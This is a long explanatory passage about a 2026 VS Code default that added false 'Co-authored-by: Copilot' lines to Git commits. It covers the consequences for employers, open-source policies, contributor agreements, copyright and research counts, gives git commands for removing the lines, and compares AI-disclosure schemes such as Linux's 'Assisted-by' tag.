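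Microsoft also had better ways to count Copilot usage. It announced in the VS Code 1.118 release notes that Copilot would move to usage-based billing on 1 June, which requires Microsoft to measure usage directly. False co-author lines in Git histories wouldn't change those measurements, but they could have raised a public count of co-authored commits on GitHub, which is closer to what the commenters had in mind.

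The strongest evidence against the theory is the date of pull request 312880. Microsoft stopped counting inline suggestions on 27 April, before either Hacker News thread existed, and those suggestions probably accounted for a large share of the lines that `all` produced. A team trying to increase the number of credits would be unlikely to remove such a large source of them after five days. A usage target may still have influenced the original decision, but carelessness about a label that seemed harmless explains the known facts at least as well.

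### What version 1.119 changed and what Microsoft promised

Pull request 313931 set both defaults back to `off`, according to Penligent. It also made VS Code leave out the co-author line whenever `chat.disableAIFeatures` is on, and it stopped a component called `AiContributionFeature` from starting when the user has disabled or hidden the AI features. Judging by its name and Penligent's description, this component tracks AI edits while the user works, and the Git extension relies on the results.

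None of these changes would help someone who keeps the AI features on, chooses `all` and accepts a completion that VS Code wrongly attributes to Copilot. It's FOSS described the fix as covering both the detection and the default, but that may refer only to switching off the tracking.

Microsoft gave a fuller statement in issue 314311 on VS Code's public issue list. The issue's number shows that it was opened after pull request 313931, probably by a few days. Microsoft promised that VS Code would not credit AI for changes AI had not made, and would get the user's consent before adding a co-author line. It also promised to review the line's wording and Microsoft's testing.

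Seven months later, the default was still `off`. Visual Studio Code's *Staging and committing changes*, as of 5 December 2026, lists the same three values as in March. A user who never changes the setting therefore gets no co-author line, which minimally meets the promise of consent.

Visual Studio Code does not appear to ask users before adding each co-author line. The documented steps for making a commit are to review the staged files, type a message and select Commit, with no request for approval. The documentation tells users to review and edit an AI-generated commit message before committing, but describes no way to review or edit the co-author line. An undocumented prompt could exist, though that would be a strange omission.

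A programmer could also get the line without choosing it. In adithyassekhar's thread, TurboTimon recommended turning the setting off in `.vscode/settings.json`, a file that a project can share with everyone who works on it. A project could presumably use the same file to set `all` for its contributors, in which case the project would have consented rather than the individual programmer.

The credit line still begins "Co-authored-by", while some other projects prefer "Assisted-by" for AI help. Visual Studio Code now defines `chatAndAgent` without naming Copilot, but that affects only the setting's description. Microsoft may have reviewed the credit line's wording and decided to keep it.

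The documentation doesn't show whether VS Code still mistakes other completions for Copilot's. It describes what the setting is supposed to do, and that description was much the same in April, when the detection was wrong. A review of testing wouldn't appear there either. Vasyura had made better tests a condition for changing the default again, and by December Microsoft had not changed it.

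## What a false co-author line affects and how to remove it

Version 1.119 returned the setting to `off`, which prevented most new false credits but did not change existing commits. Those commits still name Copilot, and anyone who can read a project's history can draw conclusions from that.

The best-documented consequence is small. A developer on a codec project hosted by 3GPP, the body that sets technical standards for mobile networks, opened an issue, 3GPP's *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code*, to remove the Copilot line from one commit. A matching merge request (another name for a pull request), 3GPP's *Resolve "Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code"*, proposed the correct message and asked a colleague to review it. The code needed no repair, so the fix took only some of two people's time. The issue attributes the line to a VS Code bug but doesn't mention whether the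 developer had accepted anything from Copilot, so even this credit may be disputed rather than false.

People feared worse than this, with much less evidence.

### Employers that ban unapproved AI tools

Some companies let programmers use only approved AI tools, because a coding assistant can send source code to another company's servers. An employer could enforce the rule by searching its repositories for co-author lines, and a false line would look like a breach. Windows Central took its headline about lost jobs from a comment by the user PufPufPuf2, who wrote, "Now I could look like I use a not-company-approved AI." Neither the comment nor the article names anyone who lost a job or faced a complaint at work.

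The worry still has some basis, because the line could appear even when `chat.disableAIFeatures` was on. Programmers at a company that bans Copilot have an obvious reason to turn that setting on, so the people with the most to lose from a false credit were among those who got one.

A programmer accused of using Copilot would have a decent defence, because Microsoft has admitted the fault and the commit's date shows whether it was made while VS Code had the fault. The employer could also check its network logs for traffic to Copilot, which would be better evidence than the co-author line. But the programmer couldn't prove from the commit alone that Copilot wasn't used.

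At companies that require AI use, a false line could cause the opposite error by making an employee look compliant. The error would probably go unnoticed because nobody would have a reason to complain.

### Projects that refuse AI-written code

Open-source projects have been writing rules on AI contributions, mostly in 2026. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) searched the 2,000 most popular GitHub repositories and found 245 with such a policy, then added 36 from well-known projects and organizations. Of the 281 policies, 14.9% forbid AI in code contributions and 83.3% permit or encourage it. A false credit would therefore make a commit look like a banned contribution in about 42 of these projects. Most of the 2,000 repositories have no AI policy that it could break.

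Where a project bans AI contributions, the penalty can be harsh. Hora and colleagues recorded countermeasures against low-quality AI contributions, including aggressively closing pull requests and banning users. A volunteer with no reputation in the project might not get a chance to explain that the co-author line is false.

Even projects that welcome AI can object to the line. Nearly half the policies require contributors to disclose AI use, but the required method varies, and some forbid the "Co-authored-by" trailer altogether, so even an accurate Copilot credit would break their rules.

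Maintainers also act on suspected AI use when commits have no AI co-author line. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, although the commits carried no AI credit and the contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. Over 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. A Copilot co-author line would have made the contributor's account even harder to believe.

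In projects without a ban, a false credit will probably just draw some extra attention. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (Kraishan, 2025) compared the reception of 14,300 GitHub commits. Those that explicitly credited AI drew 23% more questions and 21% more comments, but no more hostility. The choice of tool predicted the reception far better than the credit did. The study looked at developers' own mentions of AI and can't show that the credit caused the extra questions, but it gives little reason to think that a credit alone turns reviewers against a change.

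### Contributor agreements

Many projects accept code only from people who have signed a contributor license agreement (CLA), in which they give the project permission to use their code and confirm that they have the right to contribute it. A bot usually checks each pull request for signatures. Copilot can't sign a CLA, so a bot that checks for its signature won't find one.

In March 2026, the contributor license agreement (CLA) check got stuck on a pull request to CPython, the main implementation of the Python language. The contributor had asked GitHub's Copilot agent to fix a bug. They thought the joint credit was the cause and asked about it in *CLA Bot and AI Agents?*, a thread on Python's forum. A participant checked the commits and found that Copilot was the author and the human was the co-author. Python's bot reads only the author field, and co-author lines are "never considered".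 The contributor got past the check by rewriting the commits under their own name.

Copilot had written the code, so this wasn't a false credit, and a co-author line didn't cause it. VS Code's false line would have passed CPython's check because the human remains the author of those commits.

On 10 April 2026, twelve days before VS Code 1.117 came out, the steering committee of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers, banned contributors from listing AI tools as co-authors. It also announced that EasyCLA, the service that checks whether contributors have signed a contributor license agreement (CLA), now covered co-authors as well as authors. The committee's stated reason was that an AI can't sign a CLA. Burns (2026), replying to *Updates to the AI usage policy* from a Microsoft address, complained that contributors would now have to re-author Copilot's commits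 under their own names, which he called "busywork". Benjamin Elder, speaking for himself, answered that the check now applied to all co-authors, including humans, and that leaving them out had been a misconfiguration.

A Kubernetes contributor who installed VS Code 1.117 and changed no settings could therefore have broken the new rule by pressing the Commit button. So could one who had used Copilot and disclosed it in the pull request's description, as Kubernetes requires. In that case, the new default caused the problem even when VS Code correctly detected that Copilot had been used.

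The check itself would probably have failed too. According to the Linux Foundation's *EasyCLA and Co-Author Compliance Guide*, the service tries to match each co-author line to a GitHub account by email address, then by the name before the address. If it matches "Copilot" to an account, it reports a missing agreement, and if it finds no account, it reports an unknown author. An administrator can exempt a bot, but Kubernetes had just explained why it wouldn't exempt AI tools.

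Few other projects faced this risk, because EasyCLA doesn't check co-authors unless an organization asks for it. None of the coverage describes a Kubernetes pull request that stalled over a false line. If one did stall, the contributor could have deleted the line and asked for a new check, and might not have thought it worth mentioning.

### Copyright

On FreeBSD Forums, one member imagined the line as a "poison pill" for projects that want to change their license. Changing a license generally requires permission from everyone who owns copyright in the code, so a project might now have to ask Copilot. The same member worried that Microsoft could reuse GPL code, whose license requires derived works to stay open, by claiming Copilot wrote both versions. Another member asked whether later commits must explicitly revoke the co-authorship.

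US law gives these fears little support. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. The US Copyright Office took the same position in its January 2025 report on copyrightability. It said that people who use AI as a tool don't lose protection for what they wrote themselves, or for their creative selection and changes, but that prompts alone generally don't make someone the author of the output. The Office decides case by case how much a person contributed. In its 2023 guidance, it also tells applicants not to name an AI tool, or the company behind it, as a co-author merely because they used it.

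Copilot therefore can't hold a share of the copyright or refuse permission for a new license. The line also doesn't transfer any rights to Microsoft, so there is nothing to revoke. Legal authorship depends on who created the expression, regardless of the commit message.

The line could still matter as evidence. Suppose a company sues a competitor for copying its code, and the competitor argues that nobody owns the copied part because an AI wrote it. A commit that credits Copilot would support that argument. But the line doesn't show which of the commit's contents came from Copilot or whether a person later rewrote them, and a missing line wouldn't prove that a person wrote the code. A court could weigh the line against the programmer's testimony, earlier drafts and Microsoft's admission that VS Code added such lines wrongly.

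A mistake is more likely when a company registers its copyright. The Copyright Office asks applicants to disclose AI-generated material that is more than trivial and to exclude it from their claim. A company that relied on co-author lines to identify that material might give up protection for code its own employees wrote.

### Contracts, insurance and liability

When one company buys another, the buyer's lawyers may check the commit history to see who wrote the software. Arthur warns that Copilot lines would change their conclusion. A seller who had promised that no AI wrote any of the code would have to explain the lines, and might have to pay for a closer review. A supplier could have to do the same if its contract with a customer bans AI-generated code.

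The effect on insurance is more speculative. An insurer could cite the line when disputing a claim if the policy excluded losses from AI-generated code, or if the applicant had said it used no such code. The insurer would still have to show that AI wrote the code at fault. None of the media coverage mentions a rejected claim, a failed sale or a lawsuit over a false line.

A Copilot credit also does not shift responsibility for a defect from the programmer to Microsoft. Hora and colleagues found that 43.4% of project policies explicitly hold the human contributor accountable, and Kubernetes requires contributors to understand every change they submit, whatever tool they used.

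Microsoft's own responsibility for the false statement is a separate question. Windows Central reports that, according to Vasyura, testing had caught the bug before Microsoft shipped it. That would support a claim that the company was careless, but anyone making the claim would also need to show a loss, and the only losses documented so far are some cleanup work.

### Studies that count AI commits

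Researchers rely on co-author lines because they are easy to search for. In a typical approach, *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) searched commits' author and co-author fields for "claude", "cursor" or "copilot" in any capitalization. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) used the line that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds by default to collect 7,786,771 commits by 185,517 authors over 13 months.

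Searching for agents' own accounts instead would miss most of this activity. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) identified 850,157 Claude Code commits in a collection that ran to late 2025. Only 28,154 of them (3.3%) had Claude's own address as the author, and the rest were found through text in the commit messages.

Before the incident, Copilot credits were much rarer than Claude credits. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports a GitHub search on 20 October 2025 that matched about 190,000 commits naming Copilot as author or co-author, against 2.7 million for Claude's usual address. *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (2026), a study of add-ons for Claude Code, found 27,159 commits that matched Claude and 331 that matched Copilot, as one might expect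 of projects built for Claude. Kraishan found explicit credit in 80.5% of commits that mentioned Claude and 9.0% of those that mentioned Copilot.

These figures depend as much on how the tools mark commits as on how popular they are. Copilot began as a completion tool, and Robbes and colleagues point out that the use of completions is essentially impossible to detect in a repository. VS Code's `all` value would have made some of that use visible for the first time. But anyone who plotted Copilot credits by month would have seen a jump in late April and might have mistaken the new default for a surge in use.

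The more common error is the opposite one, and many AI-written commits carry no AI label. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a mathematics project in which AI models generated every commit, but only 788 of 2,778 commits (28.4%) named an agent, because the early sessions used the developers' own Git identities. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes a company repository in which 29% of commits carry an AI co-author line, but only two of the five developers used such lines.

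For this reason, Horikawa and colleagues advise researchers to treat counts of labelled commits as a lower bound on agent activity. That is good advice as long as nearly all the labels are true. False labels raise the count, and enough of them would push it above the actual number of agent commits.

How much VS Code's fault distorts a study depends on how the study classifies commits. Horikawa and colleagues examined 7,837,946 commits, including some from April and May 2026, and identified Copilot's by its author account, so a false co-author line wouldn't put a commit in their Copilot group. However, they required human commits to carry no recognized sign of AI assistance, so the line presumably kept some commits written by people out of the human group.

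Checking matches by hand doesn't reveal whether a credit is true either. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) looked for AI credits in commits cited by GitHub's security advisories, which are public notices about software flaws. They found 498 advisories and rejected 29 because the Devin credited was a person rather than the AI agent of that name. Of the 448 advisories they accepted as directly crediting AI, 57 credit Copilot. The check established that each message contained the credit, so a false VS Code line would have passed. Segal and colleagues call these credits declarations and don't claim to have verified who wrote the code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) similarly cautions that its counts measure who committed or marked a change.

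### A hypothetical example

The total number of commits labeled as AI-assisted can look about right even when many of the labels are wrong. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a project has 1,000 commits and 200 of them had AI help. If the editor labels 90% of those 200 and mistakenly labels 5% of the other 800, it labels 220 commits in total, which is close to 200, but 40 of those labels are wrong.

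| | Line | No line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helped | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| AI did not help | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

A researcher who counts the lines gets 22%, close to the true 20%, because the 40 false lines more than make up for the 20 missing ones. That error may be tolerable in an estimate of total AI use. But 40 of the 220 lines, about 18%, are false, so a maintainer who relies on the line to decide whether to reject a commit would be wrong almost one time in five.

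The share of co-author lines that are false also depends on how common AI help is. If only 5% of the commits had AI help and the editor made errors at the same rates, just over half the lines would be false. The label is therefore less reliable for teams that rarely use AI, and for a team that never uses it, every line would be false.

### Why no count of the false lines exists

Neither Microsoft nor anyone else appears to have published a count of the commits that VS Code labelled wrongly. Searching for commits that name Copilot can't supply one, because VS Code writes the same text in true and false credits. The results would also include credits from people who turned the setting on, credits from people who had used chat or an agent, intended credits for a single accepted comma, and lines that people typed themselves.

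The new default added true Copilot credits as well as false ones, so subtracting the pre-incident count wouldn't isolate the false ones. The search would also miss private repositories and any co-author lines that disappeared when a project combined several commits into one.

Software that tries to recognize AI-written code isn't accurate enough to separate false co-author lines from true ones. Horikawa and colleagues removed the AI credits from commits and tested whether detectors could still identify the agents' work. In a realistic mix of commits, only about a third of those the best detector flagged came from agents. The detectors relied mainly on the length of the commit message, which wouldn't help when VS Code adds a Copilot line to a message that a person wrote.

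A researcher could instead take a random sample of the lines and ask the programmers what they remember. But adithyassekhar's first account of such a commit was wrong, and answers given months later would be even less reliable.

### Finding the lines

An individual project can at least list its candidates. This command searches every branch in the local copy:

```
git log --all -i --since=2026-04-22 \
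  --grep='^Co-authored-by: Copilot' \
  --format='%h %as %an %s'
```

Git prints the short ID, date, author and summary of each match. Arthur suggests a similar search starting on 15 April, but only users of the Insiders test build need to go back that far. It's better not to set an end date of 6 May, since VS Code could have kept adding co-author lines after that for anyone who updated late.

The list will also contain true credits. Before deleting a line, the commit's author should check whether Copilot helped with that commit, because removing a true credit would also make the record misleading.

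### Removing a line before sharing the commit

The easiest case is the most recent commit, if its author hasn't yet uploaded ("pushed") it:

```
git commit --amend --only
```

Git opens the message in a text editor, and the user deletes the line and saves. The `--only` option keeps changes staged in the Source Control panel out of the commit. Doing this in a terminal also avoids the co-author setting.

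For an older commit, the user gives the ID of the earliest one that needs correcting, here `3f9c2ab`:

```
git rebase -i 3f9c2ab~1
```

Git then lists the commits, each with `pick` beside it. The user changes `pick` to `reword` for each commit with a faulty message, and Git opens those messages one by one for editing. This method suits a simple series of commits, but by default it flattens a history that contains merges.

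Arthur also gives a `git filter-branch` command that strips the Copilot line from the last 50 commits. The command deletes true credits along with false ones. Git's manual also warns against `filter-branch` and recommends a separate tool, `git filter-repo`. For a few commits, `reword` is safer because the user sees each message.

If the commits are in an open pull request on the contributor's own branch, the contributor can still rewrite them and replace the uploaded version with `git push --force-with-lease`. Git rejects the push if someone else has since added work to the branch. Rewriting the commits also fixes a failed EasyCLA check, once the contributor asks the service to run it again. Alternatively, a maintainer can accept the pull request with a "squash merge", which combines its commits into one, and delete the co-author line from the new commit message.

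### What rewriting changes

Rewriting a shared history causes more trouble because each commit contains the ID of the one before it. Suppose a project has four commits, A, B, C and D, and someone removes a line from B's message. The corrected B gets a new ID. C contains B's old ID, so Git has to create a new C, and then a new D for the same reason. The project's files don't change, but Git has replaced three of the four commits.

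The new commits also lose their original cryptographic signatures, because a signature covers the exact contents of a commit, including the ID of its parent commit. The person rewriting the history can sign the new commits with their own key, but not with their colleagues' keys. Removing one false co-author line could therefore remove the signatures that linked dozens of later commits to the people who made them.

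Colleagues who have the old commits need to switch to the new ones, or their next merge may bring the old ones back. Release tags still point to the old history unless someone moves them. Outside links to the old commits can also break. The advisories studied by Segal and colleagues contain 25,601 references to GitHub commits by full ID, which users rely on to find security fixes. GitHub may display a replaced commit for a while, but it can eventually delete one that no branch or tag uses.

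### When to add a correction instead

For commits that other people have already built on, a correction is usually the better choice. Git can create a commit that changes no files, using `git commit --allow-empty`, with a message like this:

```
Correct the authorship of commit 3f9c2ab

VS Code added an AI co-author line to that commit by
mistake. A person wrote all of the code in it.
```

Correcting the credit in a new commit keeps every existing commit ID and signature, and gives auditors or lawyers a dated explanation. The commit message shouldn't repeat the false line in full, because GitHub or a researcher's search could count it as another credit. Developers at 3GPP probably did something similar, since a merge request normally adds commits to a branch and leaves the existing ones unchanged.

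Git can also attach a note to the faulty commit with `git notes add`, without changing the commit's ID. But Git doesn't share notes by default, so most people who copy the project would never see the note.

Neither method removes the original line, so GitHub will still show Copilot beside the old commit and automated searches will still count it. Maintainers might reasonably accept that if the credit is annoying but harmless. If the line breaks a contract or blocks a signing check, they may have to rewrite the history, and should first agree on a time with everyone who uses the repository.

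## Other ways to record AI help in code

Ways to record AI help differ in how much help triggers the record, whether it covers a whole commit or single lines, how it is worded, whether it is on by default, and whether the user sees it before committing. By default, VS Code 1.117 added a "Co-authored-by" line covering the whole commit for any amount of AI help, without showing it to the user first. Other tools and projects have made different choices, and the Linux project has changed its approach twice in a few months.

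### Agents that credit themselves

Claude Code also adds a "Co-authored-by" trailer by default, as VS Code did, but it does so when it makes a commit itself. It includes the trailer in the commit message it writes, so it doesn't need to work out afterwards where each edit came from. Unless the user has let it run commands without asking, it shows them the Git command, including the message, before running it. The user can ask for a different message or turn the credit off in the settings.

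This method avoids VS Code's fault but can go wrong in other ways. A programmer who writes code by hand and asks Claude Code to commit it can end up with Claude as a co-author. If Claude writes the code and the programmer commits it from the command line, the co-author line is missing. The credit records who ran Git, which is usually a fair guide to who wrote the code, because people who ask an agent to commit have mostly had it write the code too.

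OpenAI's Codex, a similar agent, added its own attribution in February 2026, two months before VS Code changed its default. It is less clear whether Codex's attribution is on by default, so Codex is weaker support than Claude Code for Vasyura's point that other tools do the same.

Copilot also has a cloud agent, which works in the background on a task someone has assigned to it. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* explains that Copilot is the author of every commit the agent makes, and the person who assigned the task is the co-author. If the agent had fixed the invoice export, the record might look like this:

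```
Author: Copilot

Fix date format in invoice export

Co-authored-by: Alice Person <alice@example.com>
Agent-Logs-Url: (link to the session log)
```

This is closer to Git's own definition of an author than a co-author line for Copilot would be. Unlike an ordinary co-author line, the last trailer links to the full session log, where a reviewer can find out why Copilot made a change.

The log is only useful to people who can open it, and a project that leaves GitHub might lose access. Naming Copilot as the author also causes problems with contributor agreements, as the CPython contributor found. The person who assigned the task doesn't see each message before the agent commits, but can read them all in the pull request before anyone merges the work.

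### Why Linux chose "Assisted-by"

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have argued about disclosure since mid-2025. In June of that year Sasha Levin, one of the developers, gave a talk about a kernel patch he had generated with a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind these assistants. According to LWN, a Linux news site, this surprised the maintainer who had accepted the patch. Another developer, David Alan Gilbert, then proposed a "Generated-by" tag. ("Tag" is the kernel developers' word for a trailer.)

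Steven Rostedt suggested treating AI as another developer and crediting it for any help that would earn a person credit. Kees Cook replied in July 2025 that Linux already had tags for that, including "Co-developed-by". His example put a sign-off from the LLM after that tag, with a mock email address ending in "legal.standing".

Linux contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, which states that they have the right to submit the code. Every co-developer has to sign off too. An LLM can't certify anything, so it couldn't meet the kernel's usual requirements for a co-author credit.

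The eventual rules, in Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, keep the two matters apart. AI agents must not add "Signed-off-by". The human who submits the patch reviews the generated code, checks its license, signs off and takes full responsibility. AI help goes in a separate trailer, which at first named the agent and the model:

```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
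```

The last two words are optional and name conventional programs that analyse code. Contributors leave out basic tools such as compilers and editors, so the rule is awkward to apply to inline suggestions, which are AI output but come from an editor.

"Assisted-by" implies less than "Co-authored-by", because a person can assist with a text without writing any of it. GitHub also doesn't show a second profile picture for it. Microsoft has promised to review the wording of its own credit line, and "Assisted-by" is the obvious alternative.

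It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reported that the policy shipped with Linux 7.0. Levin had pushed for a written consensus at a maintainers' meeting late in 2025, and he promised to write one but didn't commit to enforcing it. Many contributors never noticed the policy. In March the kernel's main guide to submitting patches still didn't mention the requirement, and Corbet, in *[PATCH] docs*, proposed a short addition, hoping a few more people would see it.

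### The argument over model names

On 1 July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, proposed replacing the agent and model with "LLM". He complained that the kernel's Git history had begun to work like "a free advertising platform" for AI companies, and he couldn't see what anyone would do with the details. The shorter tag would still alert reviewers who wanted to take extra care. He would have preferred to stop requiring disclosure altogether, because few people outside the core contributors bothered with it.

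Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, answered with two reasons he remembered from earlier discussions. If a court ruled against a particular model over copyright, or if a model turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw, the developers could find the commits it might have affected. Corbet wouldn't guess whether either use would ever matter. He counted 706 commits with the tag in the first test release of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. He considered a rule that everybody ignores "less than useful" and wanted the developers either to enforce it or to drop it.

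The model name is the only part of the tag that serves Corbet's two purposes. If the tag contains only "LLM", developers can't use it to find which commits to recheck when one product proves faulty. Even with model names, a search that finds 5% of commits would probably miss many of those that need rechecking, because the real share of AI-assisted commits is unknown and probably much larger.

Jeff Layton went further the next day and proposed removing the requirement. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, objected that he needed the tag to decide how to review a patch. He had no interest in statistics and didn't care what the tag said, and he noted that some companies forbid staff to reveal the model's name. Laurent Pinchart also used the information when reviewing, partly to set priorities, but he would accept any readable statement. Theodore Ts'o, who in 2015 had worried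 about people being listed as co-authors without their permission, supported making the model's name optional because some developers use unreleased products whose names aren't public.

Several developers thought that everyone was asking for the wrong fact. Jori Koolstra argued that what mattered was the purpose the LLM had served. David Hildenbrand drafted a version that asked for a brief description after the tag and applied only when AI had generated "significant portions" of the code, comments or patch description. Konstantin Ryabitsev had taught his agent to add a few keywords. The proposals looked like this:

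```
Assisted-by: LLM
Assisted-by: LLM # generate some test cases
Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]
```

The second and third forms are far more useful to a reviewer. A reviewer probably has reason to look harder at the code if an LLM designed the fix, but not if it only translated the patch description.

Hildenbrand's draft also addressed how much help counts, which the kernel's rule had left open. In another message in the thread, a developer asked what level of assistance required a tag, giving examples that included a patch generated in one go and one that the author had carefully reviewed. The draft's standard of "significant portions" isn't precise, but it wouldn't require people to report trivial help, such as adding a comma.

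The kernel developers adopted Brauner's simple version. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed it again on 22 July, still nervous about whether there was a consensus. At least one maintainer was deleting the tags before applying patches, and Corbet asked whether the change would stop that. Other developers approved it. The Linux kernel documentation now gives the format as `Assisted-by: LLM`, with analysis tools optionally listed. The format doesn't include a description of how anyone used the LLM, and the documentation sets no minimum amount of help.

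### Linux turns against the tag

Levin, whose AI-generated patch had set off the debate, proposed dropping the requirement only a few months after the new format took effect. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), about 10% of the 18,533 commits he counted for Linux 7.3 had the tag, but developers believed AI use was much more common. Some contributors didn't know about the rule, and others deliberately ignored it. The share was about double what Corbet had found in July, which could mean better compliance, more AI use or both.

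Kroah-Hartman now supported removal, but the maintainers still wanted to know how contributors had made a patch. According to an LWN report quoted in LPAR's critical blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026), the suggestion was to put this information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Reviewers read that letter, but Git doesn't store it with the commits.

A cover letter gives reviewers the signal that Kroah-Hartman said in July he wanted. It does little for someone who investigates a flaw three years later and has only the commit. LPAR correctly complains that nobody will readily be able to tell whether an LLM introduced a defect, but this was mostly true already because nine in ten commits were untagged.

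The tag may also have been losing its meaning because a tag for any AI help would end up on every commit if the project itself ran LLMs on every patch. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that kernel developer Jakub Kicinski announced in August that there was money to use Meta's LLMs for reviewing patches and for writing and editing commit messages. Koolstra had already asked in July whether LLM-based review would need a tag as well.

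Pinchart still wanted clear expectations, even if some people ignored them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say over it, replied that "We're not going to make stupid rules" against using particular tools, and that developers should understand their code regardless of the tools they used to write it. This is a good argument against a ban but a weaker one against disclosure, since a contributor can use any tool they like and still add a tag.

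Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) prematurely treated the change as settled, and Posch was certain it would go ahead. Linuxiac was more careful, reporting on 16 October that the patch had support from several prominent maintainers but had not yet been merged. Whether or not it is merged, a human must still sign off on the code, and the contributor remains fully responsible for it.

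### Zig's ban

The Zig programming language project forbids AI-assisted code. It therefore doesn't have to settle how a commit should word an AI credit or whether tools should add one by default, since no acceptable commit should have any AI help to record. But a ban makes it harder to decide how much help counts. On a strict reading, accepting a single comma from an AI tool breaks the rule, and a maintainer would have no way to detect it. A ban relies on contributors' honesty at least as much as a disclosure rule does, and gives them more reason to hide their use of AI.

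Most of the popular open-source projects that Hora and colleagues searched had no AI policy, so their count doesn't support Posch's claim that most projects have banned or heavily restricted LLM-based contributions. Zig and Linux have policies near opposite ends of the range, and neither is typical.

### Tracking single lines with Git AI

A trailer describes a whole commit, so a reader can't tell which of 200 changed lines came from Copilot. Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, keeps a record for each line. It works in four steps:

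1. Before and after an AI agent edits a file, the agent notifies Git AI.
2. Git AI saves a small record of the edit, a "checkpoint", marked as human or AI.
3. When the user commits, Git AI combines the checkpoints into a log that links ranges of lines to agent sessions.
4. It attaches the log to the commit as a Git note.

Git AI's sample note lists lines 6 to 8 of a file under a Copilot session, along with the model and the name of the person who used it. Copilot added eight lines in that session, and the note lists three as accepted. Git AI therefore seems to record which lines survived until the commit, not just that Copilot edited the file. After the commit, Git AI prints a summary, which in one example was 92% AI, 6% human and 2% mixed.

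The note can also link to the session transcript, so a colleague who finds a strange line can look up what the programmer asked for. Git AI updates its logs when someone amends, rebases or squashes commits. Ordinary Git notes are easily lost in these operations.

This takes more setup than a trailer. Every programmer has to install Git AI, which covers only tools that support it. To record Copilot's work, Git AI relies on a VS Code extension. Git AI's *GitHub Copilot* says that in companies with Copilot Enterprise, the extension receives nothing until an administrator enables a preview feature. Colleagues without Git AI won't normally see the notes.

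Git AI's developers call detecting AI code an "anti-pattern" (a common but bad solution) and prefer to have agents report the lines they wrote. But their Copilot extension listens for events related to Copilot's insertions, including accepted completions. If VS Code attributed an insertion to the wrong source, Git AI might well repeat the mistake and record it for specific lines.

Line-level records also raise a privacy question. Transcripts can contain passwords or customers' data, so Git AI stores them outside Git, either on the programmer's computer or in a separate store for the team. Its statistics include how long each person waited for the AI, and the paid version has dashboards comparing tools and teams. Managers might find these useful, but some of the programmers who objected to one line in a commit message would probably object much more strongly to this tracking.

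### Spinellis's detailed headers

In *Documenting AI-generated code commits*, last revised in July 2026, Diomidis Spinellis, a software engineering researcher, proposes recording far more than a name. His headers are trailers that name the tool and the model, summarize the task, quote the prompts, count the tokens (the units of text an LLM processes) and list the roles the AI played. Responses and reasoning are optional. For the invoice fix, they might look like this, with invented token counts:

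```
AI-Tool: GitHub Copilot
AI-Model: (name of the model)
AI-Task: Correct the dates in exported invoices
AI-Prompt-1: Why do American customers see the day first?
AI-Prompt-2: Use the date format from each account
AI-Tokens: input=5200, output=340
AI-Role: explanation, bug-fixing
```

The roles include explanation, design and analysis, in which the AI may not write any of the committed text. Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot why the invoice export gets its dates wrong and then types the fix by hand. The fix would correctly count as human-written under both VS Code's line and Git AI's log, but only Spinellis's headers would show that the idea came from the chatbot.

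Spinellis argues that a company can use such records to trace the cause of an old fault, find similar faults and compare what AI costs with what it achieves. His own example illustrates the last use, because a change that ended with a heading moving from 10 to 12 pixels involved more than 400,000 cached tokens. Teachers could use the headers to assess students' work, and reviewers could adjust how they review code, because people and AI make different kinds of mistake.

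The main drawback is the extra work. Spinellis acknowledges that this information is typically hard to get in a standard form, so he asks that developers add the headers themselves and that bots be set up to add them. Linux contributors often left out a two-word tag, and few people are likely to copy out their prompts unless a tool does it for them. Quoting prompts would also make some commit messages longer than the code and could expose confidential material. Spinellis allows the headers to go in Git notes instead, which would keep the messages short but hide the headers from most readers.

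### The schemes compared

| Scheme | What triggers a record | What it covers | Wording | On by default | Seen before the commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VS Code 1.117 | Any accepted AI code | Commit | "Co-authored-by" | Yes | No |
| Claude Code | Claude Code makes the commit | Commit | "Co-authored-by" | Yes | Usually |
| Copilot cloud agent | The agent makes the commit | Commit | Copilot as author | Yes | No, but before merging |
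| Linux, after July 2026 | AI tools contributed | Commit | "Assisted-by: LLM" | No, people add it | Yes |
| Git AI | A supported tool reports an edit | Lines | Tool, model and session | Once installed | On request |
| Spinellis's headers | AI played any role | Commit | "AI-Tool", "AI-Role" and others | No, people add them | Yes |

VS Code had the hardest task of the six. A cloud agent can safely sign everything it commits, and Linux lets contributors judge whether to credit AI. VS Code had to infer from a mix of human and AI edits whether to add a credit to a person's own commit, and it did so without asking them to confirm it.

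### The case for recording by default

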